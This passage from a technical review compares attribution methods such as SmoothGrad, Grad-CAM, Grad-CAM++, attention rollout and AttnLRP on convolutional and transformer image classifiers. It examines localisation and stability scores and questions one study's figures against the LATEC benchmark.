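| MobileViT-v2 | 0.90 / 0.46 | 0.92 / 0.44 | 0.90 / 0.55 | 1.00 / 0.55 | 1.00 / 0.51 |
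| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.86 / 0.43 | 0.92 / 0.43 | 0.90 / 0.54 | 0.70 / 0.39 | 0.44 / 0.28 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.66 / 0.38 | 0.92 / 0.45 | 0.92 / 0.57 | 0.55 / 0.27 | 0.56 / 0.30 |

SmoothGrad has the best average rank in the pointing game, 2.94 among the eleven methods that run on every network. Its average score is almost the same as Grad-CAM's, about 0.87, but Grad-CAM is nearly perfect on some networks and fails on others. The study found a statistically significant difference only between SmoothGrad and two methods, the plain gradient and gradient times input, so SmoothGrad's lead over the rest could be due to chance.

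On exact masks, SmoothGrad's advantage over the plain gradient mostly disappears for ResNet-50 (0.46 for SmoothGrad, 0.44 for the plain gradient), and the plain gradient is slightly better on MobileViT-v2. A few extreme derivatives can determine where a plain gradient map peaks, and SmoothGrad's averaging removes many of them. This moves the peak onto the object without moving much of the map's total score there. Grad-CAM's perfect pointing-game scores also fall on exact masks, to between 0.51 and 0.60.

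VarGrad beats SmoothGrad on exact masks for seven of the eight networks and ties on the other. Part of this lead may arise because VarGrad is a variance, so its scores behave like squared derivatives, and squaring increases the highest-scoring pixels' share of the total score. For example, if the object covers a fifth of the image and scores 2 while the background scores 1, the EBPG is 0.33. Squaring every score raises it to 0.50 without changing the order of the pixels. In the pointing game, where squaring has no effect, SmoothGrad beats VarGrad on six networks, so it is unclear whether VarGrad would also select a better set of top pixels.

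### Smoother maps, but not always more faithful ones

The next table compares the plain gradient with SmoothGrad on two metrics, max-sensitivity and faithfulness estimate. Max-sensitivity measures how much the map changes when the image changes slightly. Faithfulness estimate is the correlation between attributions and drops in the class score.

| Network | Max-sensitivity, plain | Max-sensitivity, SmoothGrad | Faithfulness estimate, plain | Faithfulness estimate, SmoothGrad |
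|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.770 | **0.242** | **0.138** | 0.107 |
| ViT-B/16 | 2.692 | **0.699** | −0.050 | **−0.034** |
| Swin-B | 1.240 | **0.638** | **0.159** | 0.030 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.892 | **0.254** | **0.228** | −0.269 |
| MaxViT-S | 1.123 | **0.500** | **0.307** | −0.328 |
| MobileViT-v2 | 0.804 | **0.275** | **0.044** | −0.037 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.787 | **0.270** | 0.114 | **0.132** |
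| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.930 | **0.299** | **0.156** | 0.085 |

SmoothGrad lowers max-sensitivity on all eight networks, by a factor of 1.9 to 3.9. This is the most consistent result in the study, and it agrees with the theory of smoothing. But the study tests only three altered copies of each image, so it probably misses the changes that would disturb the maps most.

The plain gradient scores better than SmoothGrad on faithfulness estimate for six of the eight networks. The largest gaps are on PVT-v2 and MaxViT-S, where replacing pixels that SmoothGrad ranks highly tends to lower the class score less than replacing pixels it ranks low. Yet on both networks, SmoothGrad's peak is on the object more often than the plain gradient's. The faithfulness scores do not settle which method is more faithful, because both methods measure marginal response, and replacing pixels with a fill is a poor test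 of that.

The study also takes the absolute value of every map before testing it, which harms contribution methods in particular. Suppose four pixels contribute 3, 1, −1 and −3 to a linear score. Removing each pixel lowers the score by its contribution, so the signed map has a correlation of 1 with the drops in score. The absolute values are 3, 1, 1 and 3, which have a correlation of 0 with the same drops. A low faithfulness estimate for Integrated Gradients or gradient times input in this study may therefore come from the lost signs.

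### Why Grad-CAM fails on linear attention

Grad-CAM finds the object well on most of the transformers but not on EfficientViT. On EfficientViT-B2, Grad-CAM's pointing-game score of 0.55 is below that of a random peak, and its EBPG of 0.27 is not far above the 0.18 of a uniform map. The network does have a final 7 by 7 grid, the same size as Swin-B's.

Nishankar and colleagues attribute the failure to linear attention, which they say makes the cells of this grid similarly active. Over 20 images, the variation in strength between cells, relative to the average, was 0.29 on EfficientViT and 0.56 on Swin-B. When all the cells are similarly active, small differences determine which one Grad-CAM ranks highest. Suppose one feature map has a value of 10 at the object and 9 in a corner, and another has 10 and 8. With weights of 1 and −0.9, the object's cell scores 10 − 9 = 1 and the corner scores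 9 − 7.2 = 1.8, so the map peaks in the corner even though both features are strongest at the object.

Linear attention also lets every cell draw on the whole image, but this cannot fully explain Grad-CAM's failure, because attention in ViT-B/16 does the same and Grad-CAM scores 0.93 there. The flatter features are a more specific possible cause, but 20 images show only that they occur together with the failure. The corner cell may also have a large influence on the class score. In that case, Grad-CAM correctly reports which cell the network uses, and the mistake is to assume that the cell's information comes from the same place in the image.

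### Grad-CAM++'s unstable denominator

Grad-CAM++ has a separate fault on networks with global attention. Its coefficient for position (i, j) of a feature map is

α_ij = D₂ / (2D₂ + D₃ Σ_ab A_ab),

where D₂ and D₃ are the second and third derivatives of the output with respect to the activation at that position, and A_ab are the activations of the whole map. If D₂ is 1 and the other term is −1.99, the denominator is 0.01 and the coefficient is 100. If a tiny change in the image moves that term to −2.01, the coefficient becomes −100. Grad-CAM averages first derivatives instead and never divides by such a number.

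Nishankar and colleagues recomputed the max-sensitivity of Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ on 100 images. On Swin-B, the median was 0.18 for both methods. On ViT-B/16, it was 0.24 for Grad-CAM and 2.03 for Grad-CAM++, which reached 523 on its worst image. On MaxViT-S, Grad-CAM++ failed to produce a usable map for 78 of the 100 images. Nishankar and colleagues argue that under global attention every patch affects the class score through the same softmax, which produces many positive and negative higher-order terms that can cancel D₂.

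Negative activations may also contribute to the instability. If the class score is locally linear with gradient g and the output is its exponential, D₂ and D₃ are proportional to g² and g³, so the coefficient simplifies to 1 / (2 + g Σ A_ab). After a ReLU no activation is negative, and Grad-CAM++ uses only positive gradients, so the coefficient cannot exceed 1/2. Transformer features can be negative, so the denominator can reach zero. But Grad-CAM++ is stable on Swin-B, whose features can also be negative, so the size of the gradients or the type of attention must also matter.

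### Attention rollout and AttnLRP

Two of the 13 methods are designed for transformers. In ViT-B/16, a special class token collects information from the patches and passes it to the classifier. Attention rollout estimates how much of each patch reaches this token. For each layer L, it takes the matrix of attention weights A_L, averages it with the identity matrix I to account for the information that each token keeps, and multiplies the results together:

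R_L = ½(A_L + I) R_{L−1}, with R₀ = I.

The class token's row of the final matrix is the map. Suppose there are two patches and two layers. In each layer, the class token gives the patches attention weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and each patch divides its attention equally between the two. After one layer, the patches' scores are 0.4 and 0.1, a ratio of 4 to 1. After two layers, they are 0.525 and 0.225, a ratio of 2.3 to 1, because the patches have exchanged information. With more layers, the ratio approaches 1 to 1.

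On ViT-B/16, Rollout has the lowest max-sensitivity of all the methods, 0.090, but its pointing-game score of 0.64 is barely better than a random peak's. It uses neither a gradient nor a target class, so it gives the same map for every class. Its stability is therefore a poor reason to choose it for explaining a decision.

AttnLRP extends layer-wise relevance propagation to attention. An attention layer multiplies the attention weights by the values that the tokens carry, and AttnLRP divides the relevance of the product equally between the two. It then passes the attention weights' share back through the softmax. If Z_j is the number that softmax turns into the attention weight A_j, and R_j is the relevance of that weight, the rule simplifies to

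R(Z_j) = Z_j (R_j − A_j Σ_k R_k).

When Z_j is positive, a token gets positive relevance only if its share of the relevance exceeds its share of the attention. With Z values of 2 and 1, the attention weights are 0.73 and 0.27. If the relevances are 0.9 and 0.1, the rule gives about 0.34 and −0.17. A token that receives attention but contributes little evidence can therefore count against the class.

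On ViT-B/16, AttnLRP scores 0.83 in the pointing game, better than the plain gradient's 0.65 but slightly below SmoothGrad, LIME and Grad-CAM. Its max-sensitivity is 0.926. Nishankar and colleagues report no results for AttnLRP or rollout on the other transformers. Those networks lack the class token that rollout needs, and the AttnLRP software has no rules for their forms of attention.

### How reliable the numbers are

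Some of the pointing-game scores seem to come from far fewer than 1,000 images. For the five networks from PVT-v2 to EfficientViT-B2, the paper prints 55 scores to two decimal places, and 53 of them end in an even digit. With 1,000 images, about half should end in an odd digit. With 50 images, every score would be a multiple of 0.02. If these networks were tested on about 50 images, a score of 0.70 has a standard error of 0.06, and most of the smaller differences between scores could be due to chance. Grad-CAM's failure on EfficientViT-B2 would still stand out, and the exact-mask results, for which the paper states 1,000 images, confirm it.

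The faithfulness correlations fit the same explanation. They range from −0.072 to 0.085, and a single image's value typically lies about 0.23 from the average. An average over 50 images would have a standard error of about 0.033, so chance could produce this range. With 1,000 images, the standard error would be 0.007, and the largest differences would be too large to be due to chance.

The study's test of faithfulness correlation found no significant difference between the methods (p = 0.57). The test checks whether the methods rank in a consistent order across the eight networks, so it would miss a real difference that reverses from one network to another. The result therefore does not show that the measure is pure noise on any particular network. For faithfulness estimate, the p-value was 0.011 before correction for the five measures and 0.055 afterwards. Nishankar and colleagues treat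 that result as inconclusive, which seems right with only eight networks.

The reported times are also odd. SmoothGrad took 20.9 milliseconds per image on average and a single plain gradient took 31.9, although SmoothGrad has to compute a plain gradient for every noisy copy. Running the copies as one batch could save time, but it could not make SmoothGrad faster than a single gradient. VarGrad, which needs the same kind of gradients, took 40.4 milliseconds, and Integrated Gradients took 480. The plain gradient's time may include start-up time, or SmoothGrad may have used very few copies. With so few copies, its maps would also have more sampling error, so the other SmoothGrad results may not reflect how the method performs with the usual 50 copies.

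GradientSHAP's figures also need checking. Its seven max-sensitivity values on the transformers all have a zero in the third decimal place, and so do its seven values for sparseness, a measure of how concentrated a map is. No other method shows this pattern, so these values were probably rounded or entered separately.

The study used a single random seed, and its Grad-CAM results depend on the implementation. On ViT-B/16, Grad-CAM's average max-sensitivity is 1.94 in the main results but 0.27 in the 100-image repeat, which used different code and read the features from a different place. This gap is larger than most differences between methods.

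These doubts matter for the study's main conclusion, that rankings transfer poorly between architectures. The average rank correlation between two networks is 0.35 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.21 to 0.48), and the correlation between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 is only 0.17. Measurement error lowers such correlations even if the true rankings agree. On MobileViT-v2, for example, nine of the eleven methods score between 0.88 and 0.92, a difference of only two images if the test used 50 images. The failures of Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ are better evidence that the architecture matters than the low average correlation.

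### A benchmark with more measures

*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) reaches a more favourable conclusion, that method rankings usually carry over between data sets and architectures, except for LRP and the Grad-CAM family. Its benchmark, LATEC, ranks 17 methods by 20 measures of faithfulness, stability and complexity, but does not test location. The image tests use ImageNet, retinal scans and satellite photographs, with two convolutional networks and one transformer. The table gives ranks for images, where 1 is best. The transformer ranking includes three extra methods based on attention.

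| Method | Faithfulness, convolutional (of 14) | Faithfulness, transformer (of 17) | Stability, convolutional (of 14) | Stability, transformer (of 17) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected gradients | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Integrated Gradients | 6 | 6.5 | 8 | 5 |
| Plain gradient | 11.5 | 11.5 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 3 | 9.5 | 2 | 12.5 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 4 | 14 | 4.5 | 15.5 |
| LRP | 11.5 | 16.5 | 2 | 14 |

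Both benchmarks find that Grad-CAM++ does much worse on a standard vision transformer. They disagree less about transfer overall than they appear to, because LATEC includes no network with linear attention and averages over many measures, which reduces noise.

The two studies disagree more directly about expected gradients. Klein and colleagues, who treat it as the same method as GradientSHAP, recommend it as a first choice, while Nishankar and colleagues find it significantly less stable than RISE. Much of this disagreement comes from the choice of measure. Across LATEC's image results, expected gradients ranks first on three measures that divide the change in the map by the change in the input, the output or the network's internal activations. It ranks seventh on max-sensitivity, the only stability measure Nishankar and colleagues use.

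In LATEC, Klein and colleagues added SmoothGrad and VarGrad to five methods, including Integrated Gradients and expected gradients, and found no substantial gain in faithfulness or stability. They did not smooth the plain gradient, so this does not contradict the large stability gain that Nishankar and colleagues found. Expected gradients already averages many gradients, which leaves less fluctuation to remove. The two studies do disagree about concentration, since SmoothGrad made the maps more localised in LATEC but less concentrated than the plain gradient's on all eight networks in the newer study. Klein and colleagues distrust their own complexity measures, because these treat every pixel separately and penalise maps that highlight a compact region.

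The measures of faithfulness often disagree within LATEC too. For occlusion, gradient times input, ScoreCAM and DeepLIFT, the measures of a given property agreed significantly better than random rankings in only about 27 per cent of cases. Some methods rank higher on measures that work in a similar way. Occlusion scores regions, so it ranks third when the test replaces whole regions but fifteenth when it deletes pixels gradually. ROAD's rankings were negatively correlated with those of several other removal tests. LATEC reduces the influence of any one measure by averaging each method's rank across the measures, but the ranks are relative, so the top method could still be unfaithful if the others are worse.
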